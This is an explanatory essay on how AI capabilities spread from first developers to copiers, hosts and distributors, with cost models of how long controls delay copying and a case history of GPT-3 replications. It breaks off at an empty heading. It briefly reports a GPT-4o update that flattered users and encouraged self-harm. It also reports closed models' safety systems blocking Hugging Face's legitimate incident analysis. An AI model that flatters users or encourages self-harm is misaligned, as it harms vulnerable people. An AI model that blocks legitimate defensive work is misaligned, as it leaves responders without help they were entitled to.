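# How powerful AI capabilities spread from their developers to copiers and distributors, and where governance can slow them

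## How a capability passes from its first developer to the public

In AI research, diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first achieves it to other developers and then to the public. A capability is anything a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or drawing a convincing face. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) defines diffusion more narrowly, as an actor acquiring an existing "artifact", such as a trained model or an algorithm, that someone else had first. The wider sense is more useful here because most people who gain a capability do so by opening an app and never hold any artifact.

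Diffusion can be beneficial as well as harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if anyone could download them, but that keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power. Governments, developers and platforms may therefore want to slow only a few capabilities. To do that, they need to know who handles a capability as it spreads and what each of those parties could do to slow it.

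### Four roles

Four kinds of actor matter:

- An originator is the developer that first produces a capability.
- A replicator reproduces it, by its own training, by learning from another model's outputs, or by both.
- A model host is a platform that stores models for download or runs them for users. Hugging Face is a well-known example.
- A distributor is an app, app store, website, search engine or social platform that brings the capability, or its output, to the public.

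Someone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged has reproduced nothing in this sense, and counts simply as a user.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, divides the path differently, into model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. It does not distinguish the first developer from those who follow, because its subject is who should manage the risks of a model already in circulation. That distinction is essential for studying how capabilities are copied.

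The roles describe activities, so one firm can hold several. For example, xAI built the chatbot Grok, and the social network X then embedded a version in its own service. According to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, this made Grok's image generation available to a far wider audience. X is a subsidiary of xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Since xAI was not the first company to build an image generator, it counts as a replicator of that capability, and through X it is also a distributor. The Record's *EU launches formal investigation into X and Grok over sexual images* reports that the European Commission was concerned about sexual images that users had both generated and spread on the same site. According to Partnership on AI, a single firm with several roles is easier to hold responsible than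 a chain of unrelated parties, but outsiders can see less of what happens inside it.

### What there is to copy

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. The total amount of calculation used is the model's training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a first stage of training that lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

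Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, such as reading X-ray images. It needs far less data and compute than training a model from scratch, because the existing model already has general knowledge.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of a model keeps its weights in a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the adapted layer can use *W* + *BA*. The two tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as *W*. Whoever trains them can save them as a small add-on file, which works only with the base model but is very easy to share.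 Users of image generators share a great many of these files.

The developer decides how much access outsiders get to a model. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service its developer controls. Some developers of closed models offer only an app. Others offer an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and get answers back. Some also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the customers never see the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers who release weights keep back the training data and code.

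Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Today, a developer commonly sends the stronger model many questions and uses the question-and-answer pairs as training data. The practice is legitimate in itself. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google distills its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Flash versions. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

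### The routes

Cottier lists four inputs to AI development: compute, data, algorithmic insight and talent. The routes by which a capability spreads differ in which of these they provide to the replicator and which it must obtain on its own.

A developer can also reach a capability by training its own model without copying the first developer's work. Cottier uses the term "multiple discovery" for two actors who separately reach the same result, probably by drawing on the same earlier work. This limits what measures against copying can achieve, because they won't stop a rival that was about to reach the result anyway. Even an independent follower has one advantage over the first developer, because it knows the result is possible.

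Published methods give replicators algorithmic insight and spare them many of the failed experiments that came before the successful one. Staff who change employers bring the same insight, along with practical know-how that papers leave out. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that algorithmic secrets are often a few sentences long and frequently move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. Stolen documents give replicators similar material. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets; *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) puts the number of stolen pages at more than two thousand.

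Distillation mainly supplies data. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies were using it aggressively against American models. But Toner testified that distillation can shorten or replace only some phases of development, works only within a larger training process, and cannot copy a whole model. The replicator still needs a model to train, chips to train it on, and people who know how to train it.

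Weights are different because all the inputs have already gone into them. Anyone who has the file has the capability, and needs only hardware strong enough to run it, not the team or the months of work. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, said that stolen weights run at once, whereas a thief usually has to do a good deal more work before stolen trade secrets are any use.

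A replicator can get weights that a developer released or that somebody leaked or stole. The weights of the leading closed models probably take up several terabytes, which Toner thinks makes them hard but possible to steal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. Mahmood, citing a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Congress that insiders believe foreign states steal these weights regularly. A competent intelligence service would not advertise a success, so the lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance, though the insiders' belief is also weak evidence.

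In practice, replicators mix the routes. In March 2023, Stanford researchers built a working assistant called Alpaca for under $600 by fine-tuning the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Because they started from Meta's weights, they paid for very little training of their own.

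### One capability from start to finish

Suppose a company trains the first image generator that can turn a written description into a convincing photograph. It keeps the model behind an API, blocks requests that name real people, and publishes a paper on how the model works. A second developer reads the paper, trains a comparable model and releases the weights, along with a filter that anyone running the model at home can switch off. A hobbyist collects photographs of a local politician, uses them to train a LoRA (a small add-on to the released model), and uploads the file to a model host, where other people can find it by searching for her name. Someone else combines the file with the model, adds a simple interface and sells the result as an app. Customers don't need to know anything about weights or fine-tuning; they type what they want to see her doing. An app store lists the app, and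 a search engine leads people to it. A customer then posts a picture on a social network, where it reaches people who don't know it is false. The first company has had no dealings with the hobbyist, the app's seller or its customers, and its block on real names doesn't stop them because it only covers requests to its own API.

Partnership on AI examines the same problem for intimate images made without consent and identifies steps that nearly everyone involved can take. Developers can screen training data and build in filters, hosts can refuse models tailored to making such images, app makers can add detection and a way to report abuse, and social platforms can limit the spread. It also warns that these actors do not always form a single chain. With Grok, a picture could go from request to audience without passing through a separate host or app, so a rule aimed at either would not have covered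 it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Friction, and four tests for it

Measures along this path can add friction, meaning cost, delay or legal risk, but hardly any make a step impossible. An intervention point is a step where an identifiable actor can add friction.

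Obstacles to copying are useful even if a determined copier eventually gets past them, because most people are not that determined and because delay is itself valuable. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a follower's model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that part of this lag serves as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The obstacles do weaken, though, as the cost of training a model to a given performance falls over time, a trend described in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Pilz, Heim and Brown.

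Four questions help in comparing one measure with another.

1. How much cost or delay does it add for the copier? Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the most that protective training can do is make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Whether that means an afternoon or a year of work makes all the difference.

2. How few actors must comply? Toner notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, operates the overwhelming majority of the factories that can make leading-edge chips. A rule about those chips needs the cooperation of very few firms, where a rule about what people may do with a downloaded model needs that of everyone who has a copy.

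3. How easily can people avoid it? A host that bans a kind of model may find its users moving to another host, an effect known as displacement. Licenses that forbid harmful uses have a similar weakness. Partnership on AI observes that usually only the rights holder can enforce them, and that they may push users toward models with fewer conditions.

4. What does it cost legitimate users? After a security incident in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, and the providers' safety systems blocked them. Those systems, says Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Restrictions on open weights have costs as well: the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists more competition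 and access for developers in poorer regions among the things that open release makes possible.

Few measures do well on all four criteria. Strict identity checks on API customers might slow distillation considerably, and only a handful of companies would have to adopt them. But the checks would also turn away honest customers, and a replicator with enough false identities would still get in.

### Steps that nobody can take back

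A developer can reverse the release of a closed model more easily than that of an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch to it or delete the copies already on other people's computers.

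Besides giving up recall, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or strengthen a filter on copies that run elsewhere. AISI describes these options as permanently lost. A published method is just as hard to withdraw. The Stanford team took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed on GitHub.

Measures taken after an irreversible release can still help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when a host takes a model down, the removal is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. If similar models are already in circulation, one more release may add little "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what already exists. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a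 large increase in risk that no one decided on.

Partnership on AI suggests that developers of the most advanced models release them in stages, starting behind an API and publishing the weights only if they find nothing alarming. This puts the reversible steps first, but it works only if the weights don't leak during the early stages. Meta tried a similar approach with LLaMA in February 2023, giving the weights only to researchers who applied. CFG notes that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week.

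## Economic models of falling copying costs

Even if no weights leak and no developer releases any, a capability gets cheaper to copy over time. Chips and training methods improve, so smaller companies can eventually afford a result that once took a large company's budget. The economic models of this process are simple and their inputs are uncertain, but they help estimate how long a government would delay copying by doubling its cost.

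### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to a trained model into two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. Hardware price performance, *fₕ*, determines how many operations those dollars buy, so the compute budget is *b* = *fₕ*(*i*). Algorithmic efficiency, *fₐ*, determines how good a model that budget can produce, so performance is *p* = *fₐ*(*b*). Together they give

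*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time, so next year the same money will buy more operations, and the same operations will produce a better AI model. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities, such as solving coding problems, are harder to measure and can appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly. In the economic model, a capability therefore appears once performance passes a certain level.

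In 2017, for example, it cost over $1,000 to train an image recognition program to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5, a 200-fold drop. During this period, chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months. Together, those two rates would reduce the cost about 160-fold, which is close to the actual drop.

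### One improvement, two effects

The central idea comes from an earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples. Let *f*(*d*) be the performance a developer gets from *d* examples, and assume that more data always helps. After a gain in efficiency, *d* examples give the same performance that a larger number, *g*(*d*), gave before.

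Performance with the same data therefore rises from *f*(*d*) to *f*(*g*(*d*)), which Tucker and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer with some smaller quantity of data, *d′*, can also now match the result that previously required *d*, which they call the access effect. The same argument works with dollars in place of examples, and Pilz and colleagues extended it to compute. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect is the curve's shift measured to the left, and the performance effect is the same shift measured upward.

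Pilz and colleagues follow a "Capability X" through three kinds of actor: a large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. None can reach it at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has capabilities the other two lack. If Capability X is dangerous, a handful of companies will encounter it first, and they will have stronger models to defend with when everyone else gets it.

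### When leaders keep their lead

Whether leaders stay ahead depends on how performance rises with compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to performance. A leader that uses 100 times as much compute as a follower is then ahead by twice that number of points. If a new algorithm makes everyone's compute three times as effective, both gain the same number of points and the gap between them doesn't change.

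A performance ceiling lets followers catch up with the leader. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader in that field can barely improve, while the access effect keeps bringing followers up to the same level. Some ceilings are technical, because the data contain nothing more to learn, and others are practical. For example, a voice-controlled app that needs to recognize a fixed set of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

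Practical ceilings probably matter more for misuse. Once a cheap image generator can make a fake photograph that fools most people, a leading company's better generator doesn't protect them. But in direct contests such as trading or litigation, even a slight edge can be very valuable, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating these. Tucker and colleagues add that leaders have a commercial reason to stay ahead near a ceiling. If a better model increases user engagement by 5 percent, the company with the most users gains the most.

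Leading developers also keep raising their spending. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. An actor on a fixed budget can therefore catch up with every existing model while falling further behind the newest one.

### How much time a control buys

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls by a factor of three every year. After *t* years it costs $100 million divided by 3 to the power *t*. An actor with $1 million can afford it once 3 to the power *t* equals 100, which happens at *t* = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years.

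Now suppose a control multiplies the cost by *k*, perhaps by making chips harder to get. The same actor has to wait until 3 to the power *t* equals 100*k*, and the extra wait is

delay = ln *k* / ln 3 years.

Doubling the cost adds a delay of about 7.6 months, and raising it tenfold adds 2.1 years. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year instead of 3, ln *r* replaces ln 3.

The delay depends on neither the starting cost nor the actor's budget. A control that doubles the cost delays an actor with $1 million and an actor with $10 million by the same 7.6 months, though the richer one can still afford to copy sooner. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cost increase, each further 7.6 months requires doubling the cost again. A delay of just over three years takes five doublings, which make copying 32 times as expensive.

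The formula also assumes that the control stays in force at full strength. If smuggling cuts a tenfold cost increase to twofold, most of the delay disappears. If the government lifts the control before the actor would have reached the capability without it, the control causes no delay.

Slowing the fall in cost can delay copiers longer than raising the cost once. If secrecy about new methods cut the yearly fall from threefold to twofold, the $1 million actor would wait 6.6 years instead of 4.2, a longer delay than the tenfold increase would cause.

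### How fast costs really fall

These results all depend on *r*, and estimates of it vary widely. Most estimates cover only software progress, which is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

At the lower end, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This estimate is indirect evidence about copying, because the price of using a model can fall for reasons that have little to do with the cost of training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists figures like these alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

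Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared successive models and found that the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and also estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It acknowledges that this estimate might change from day to day.

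The highest estimate in this group applies specifically to followers. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the paper finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then measures how fast that minimum fell. On a weighted average across the levels, the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The weights are subjective, and the result relies on benchmark scores.

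The estimates differ partly because they address different questions. A replicator does not have to discover anything; it needs the cheapest way to match a capability that somebody else has already developed. Estimates based on the first, general stage of training miss some of the savings because they leave out much of the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Catch-up estimates may overstate the savings, because developers can train a small model to do well on tests without giving it the same ability in real work. The compute needed for a test score may then fall faster than the compute needed for the capability. For a replicator, the true figure is probably well above threefold and below 60-fold.

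Cheaper chips add to the savings from better software. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, in spurts as new generations arrive. The table multiplies four estimates of software progress by that figure and applies the delay formula to the results, again for the illustrative $100 million capability and the actor with $1 million.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper chips | Wait for the $1 million actor | Delay from doubling the cost | Delay from a tenfold cost |
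|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.0× | 4.2 years | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 4.5× | 3.1 years | 5.6 months | 1.5 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 15× | 1.7 years | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 60× (MIRI) | 89× | 1.0 year | 1.9 months | 6 months |

The threefold example above is a slow case. A government that expected a tenfold increase in cost to delay copying by two years could easily get a delay of only ten months.

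Falling costs also weaken rules that use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as dangerous models took less compute to train, and that training would eventually move to small clusters nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible.

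### Where the assumptions fail

The economic model assumes that compute is the main cost of copying, which is roughly right for large general-purpose AI models but wrong for some specialized ones. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3, a language model from the same period, took. Pilz and colleagues warn that biological design tools like AlphaFold could help someone develop a weapon. A control on large purchases of compute would not affect a training run of that size. For large models, the assumption understates the cost of copying, because a company also needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and their skills do not get cheaper every year as computing does.

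In the basic model, everyone also has the same access to efficiency improvements. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leading companies also design their own chips and get them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. To the extent that leaders keep improvements to themselves, a follower's costs fall more slowly than theirs.

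Even a published improvement may be worth more to a large company than to a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. As Epoch AI describes the results, a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as many. The advantage grew to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and would pass 20,000 times at 10²³ if the trend continued. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸, so the last figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude and deserves little trust. But if the pattern holds even partly, an individual with a few chips gets much less from the same idea than a company with a data center. Some of the progress that researchers have attributed to better algorithms would then be an effect of larger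 training runs, and would slow if those runs stopped growing.

The weakest assumption is that everyone has to train a model from scratch. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With costs falling 15-fold a year, a follower that spends a tenth as much should be about ten months behind. Yet according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The comparison is rough, since a company's total spending is not the cost of one training run and other developers also release open models. Still, followers seem to be getting help that the economic model doesn't include. An obvious candidate is distillation, which in an early case preserved 97 percent of a language model's abilities using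 about 3 percent of the original training compute.

Released weights are an even bigger shortcut. In one version of Tucker and colleagues' model, an efficiency gain multiplies everyone's data by the same factor, so the ratio between large and small actors does not change. In another, it adds the same fixed amount to everyone's supply, which helps small actors far more. A released model works like the fixed addition. Suppose a leader has 10,000 units of training compute and a hobbyist has one. If both receive a model that took 1,000 units to train, and can build on it without waste, the leader's advantage shrinks from 10,000 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

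A hobbyist who only wants to use a released model pays nothing for its training, so a control that doubles the cost of training does not delay them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal study of decisions about open release, sets the cost of acquiring a released model at zero. It adds that a lack of compute or expertise, or even a language barrier, can still keep some people from using the model well. It suggests that further work treat leaks, theft, independent development and foreign releases as separate channels, each with its own probability.

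A hypothetical example shows why that would matter. Suppose that in any year an actor has about a 20 percent chance of training the capability itself, a 10 percent chance of getting it through a leak or theft, and a 50 percent chance of getting it because another developer releases a similar model. If these are independent, steady rates, the average wait is 1/0.8 years, or 15 months. A control that completely stopped the actor's own training would extend the average wait only to 20 months.

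### When enforcement cannot keep up

The discussion so far has considered only the actor's budget. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, also considers whether the actor wants the capability enough to pay for it. Counterproliferation here means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. In Sytsma's framework, an actor acquires a capability when it is worth more to that actor than it costs. As the cost falls, more actors meet this condition, and the gap widens between the number who want access and the number a government will tolerate. The government has to close that gap through enforcement, and if the burden grows beyond what it can sustain, the regime fails even though the policy hasn't changed.

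An illustration, with numbers that are not Sytsma's, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten actors value a capability at $100 million or more, thirty at $33 million or more, ninety at $11 million or more, and so on. The cost of copying it starts at $100 million and falls by two-thirds each year, so the number of willing buyers triples annually. If the government accepts the first ten and can afford to police 260 others, it reaches its limit after three years. Doubling the enforcement budget would delay that by about seven months, nearly the same as doubling the cost of copying. If enforcement costs grew only with the square root of the number of actors, because inspectors could watch a few cloud companies rather than every customer, the original budget would last about eight years.

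Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing still have a limited use, because they deter only actors who would buy at the current price but not at a higher one. A state that values a capability at $1 billion will still buy it if the price rises from $20 million to $40 million.

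Sytsma argues that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A government therefore needs to prevent only one of the conditions. Even so, he sees controls on acquisition as a way to gain time and doubts that they can contain a capability permanently. Toner reaches a similar view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of capability falls dramatically once somebody has reached it, so she thinks preventing the spread is the wrong main goal for any period longer than a couple of years.

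### Controlling what comes after the model

Sytsma would use the time to build defenses and to control the other inputs needed to cause harm with a capability. Someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still needs genetic material, a laboratory and practical skill, all of which can stay scarce after the model becomes cheap.

If the cost of reproducing a model keeps falling, doubling the cost of an attack's other inputs eventually adds more to the attacker's expenses than doubling the cost of the model. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires a model that costs $100 million to reproduce and $5 million worth of other inputs. At first, doubling the cost of the model adds $100 million, far more than the $5 million added by doubling the cost of the other inputs. But if the model's cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $400,000 after five years. Doubling it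 then adds only $400,000, while doubling the cost of the other inputs still adds $5 million.

The argument depends on those inputs being scarce. It looks strong for biological weapons, where an attacker needs physical materials that few firms sell. But biology is also where Pilz and colleagues most fear that attackers have the advantage, and they want governments to prepare early to restrict the capabilities themselves. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker may need little beyond a computer and a target with unpatched software. In that case, the time is most useful if defenders use it to patch their software.

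Faked intimate images are even harder to control. The main input besides the model is pictures of the victim, and Tucker and colleagues cited a system that could work from 32 frames of video in 2020. Most people have more than that online. The maker of such an image may still lack an easy tool and an audience, which app stores, search engines and social networks provide.

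## Case histories of reproduced models

For a few AI models, at least, case histories can explain why a company decided to copy the model and what slowed it down afterwards, which economic estimates of how fast copying gets cheaper can't do. The most detailed is Ben Cottier's study for the think tank Rethink Priorities. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces what happened after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022. He worked from public documents and consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models and the rest studied AI governance.

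Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it learned to predict text with at least 10²³ operations of training compute and uses all its weights for every word. Seven of the nine models qualify. He kept the other two, which are weaker, because they showed where attempts fell short. He defines a "replication" strictly, as a new model with the same architecture, trained from scratch, that scores within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. Hardly any developers attempted one. Most did what he calls incremental research. They made the model larger, trained it on Korean or Chinese text, or changed the training method, and ended up with something comparable or better. He thinks they could probably have replicated GPT-3 but had more to gain from a model of their own.

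### Seven months and twenty-three months

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta published the first successful replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was also the first model of roughly GPT-3's quality whose weights outsiders could get, though they had to apply. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers would qualify. Two months after OPT-175B, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download.

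The seven months run from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. DeepMind then held back its paper for a year, so the two papers came out about a year and a half apart. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 seven months before publishing, which would mean the two models were finished about 14 months apart.

The 23-month figure is probably too low, because OPT-175B did not really match GPT-3. It scored about 2 percent lower on average across 14 benchmarks, right at the edge of Cottier's threshold, and people who used both models complained that it was much worse in practice. Cottier conceded that he probably would not count it as a successful replication if he were starting again. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. GLM-130B,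 which Tsinghua University in Beijing announced in August 2022, is a better candidate, but researchers had to apply for access to it too, and its developers had chosen which test results to highlight.

Meta's project took about 78 days, including 33 days of training. Most of the two-year lag had passed before the team began. A measure that doubled the project's length would therefore have added less than three months to the lag, but one that delayed the decision to start could have added much more. However, the project might have gone so quickly only because Meta started late, when better chips and tools were available.

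### What the second model cost

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are Cottier's 90 percent confidence intervals. He estimated the costs from the amount of compute and the price of chips, and counted the team members from the contributions listed in each paper. To get total compute, he assumed that a project uses two to five times as much as its final run, based on intuition and one expert's opinion. The second row is therefore not independent evidence of a fall in cost.

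Better hardware accounts for most of the sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used A100s, which can do 312 trillion and rented for about the same price in 2022. Meta also seems to have used its chips more efficiently, reaching a reported 47 percent of their maximum speed, compared with 21 percent for OpenAI. If those figures are comparable, each of Meta's chips did about 5.6 times as much useful work per second.

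A sevenfold drop in two years is about 2.7-fold a year, slower than even the low estimates of how fast training costs fall. One reason is that Meta copied GPT-3's design, including its inefficiencies. In March 2022, after Meta had finished training, DeepMind published a formula that exposed the biggest of them. It predicts a language model's error, *L*, from its number of weights, *N*, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, *D*:

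*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula gives it an error of about 2.00, of which 0.06 comes from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited text. The model was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, and Cottier used this to find the combination that needs the least compute for the same predicted error. It has about 15 billion weights and 1.2 trillion tokens, and takes a third of the compute. With both that recipe and the newer chips, the cost would have fallen about 21-fold over the two years, or 4.6-fold a year. DeepMind published the formula, so anyone who read the paper could make the same saving in compute.

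### What held the others back

Cottier ranks compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second, with data and algorithmic ideas far behind. He estimates that in an average project, total compute cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text, though both estimates have very wide ranges. Salaries also understate how hard it is to find people who can keep a training run going across hundreds of chips.

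Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier thinks that with a compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, because they would have had to succeed almost on the first attempt and use their own hardware. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it, because they could afford to waste more compute, but almost no such group has that much money. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every GPT-3-like model publicly known by May 2022 came from a company that did AI research and had over $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with academic or state partners.

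The failures fit this ranking, though not perfectly. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, was founded to replicate GPT-3, and the cloud company CoreWeave lent it chips for free. EleutherAI never got enough chips and ended up with a model much smaller than GPT-3. Its lead contributor estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the necessary talent, so even unlimited chips might not have been enough. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model with more weights than GPT-3, was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. Cottier could not tell whether its developers ran out of money, ran out of time, or hit a technical problem they couldn't fix.

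DeepMind and Google, OpenAI's two strongest competitors, already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Rethink Priorities, they mainly lacked the conviction that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making it larger would improve it so predictably. So the finding that ideas were a minor obstacle applies to the smaller companies, which could read about the idea in OpenAI's paper, but not to DeepMind and Google.

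### What sped them up

Publicity is the biggest accelerating factor on Cottier's list. OpenAI deliberately wrote a dull paper about GPT-3 and released it without its usual blog post. For six weeks, Google searches for the model stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code. The method hadn't changed, but the examples made its capabilities widely visible. Cottier admits he can't show that the excitement changed any leading laboratory's plans.

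Second, sponsors provided compute for some of the reproductions. CoreWeave supplied chips to EleutherAI because it was starting a cloud business and wanted someone to test its hardware. French research agencies paid for about $3 million of computing for BLOOM. Sponsors are an obvious point for intervention because there are few of them and they know whom they are helping. But the groups they helped were catching up with the leading models of 2020, and none came near the frontier of 2022.

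The third is open tools for training large models, above all Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a model across many chips, a difficult task. The developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs, all used it. Nvidia published the code but not the weights of its own Megatron model. This made commercial sense because free code encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, while free weights would let them use a model without training one.

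### Diffusion cascades

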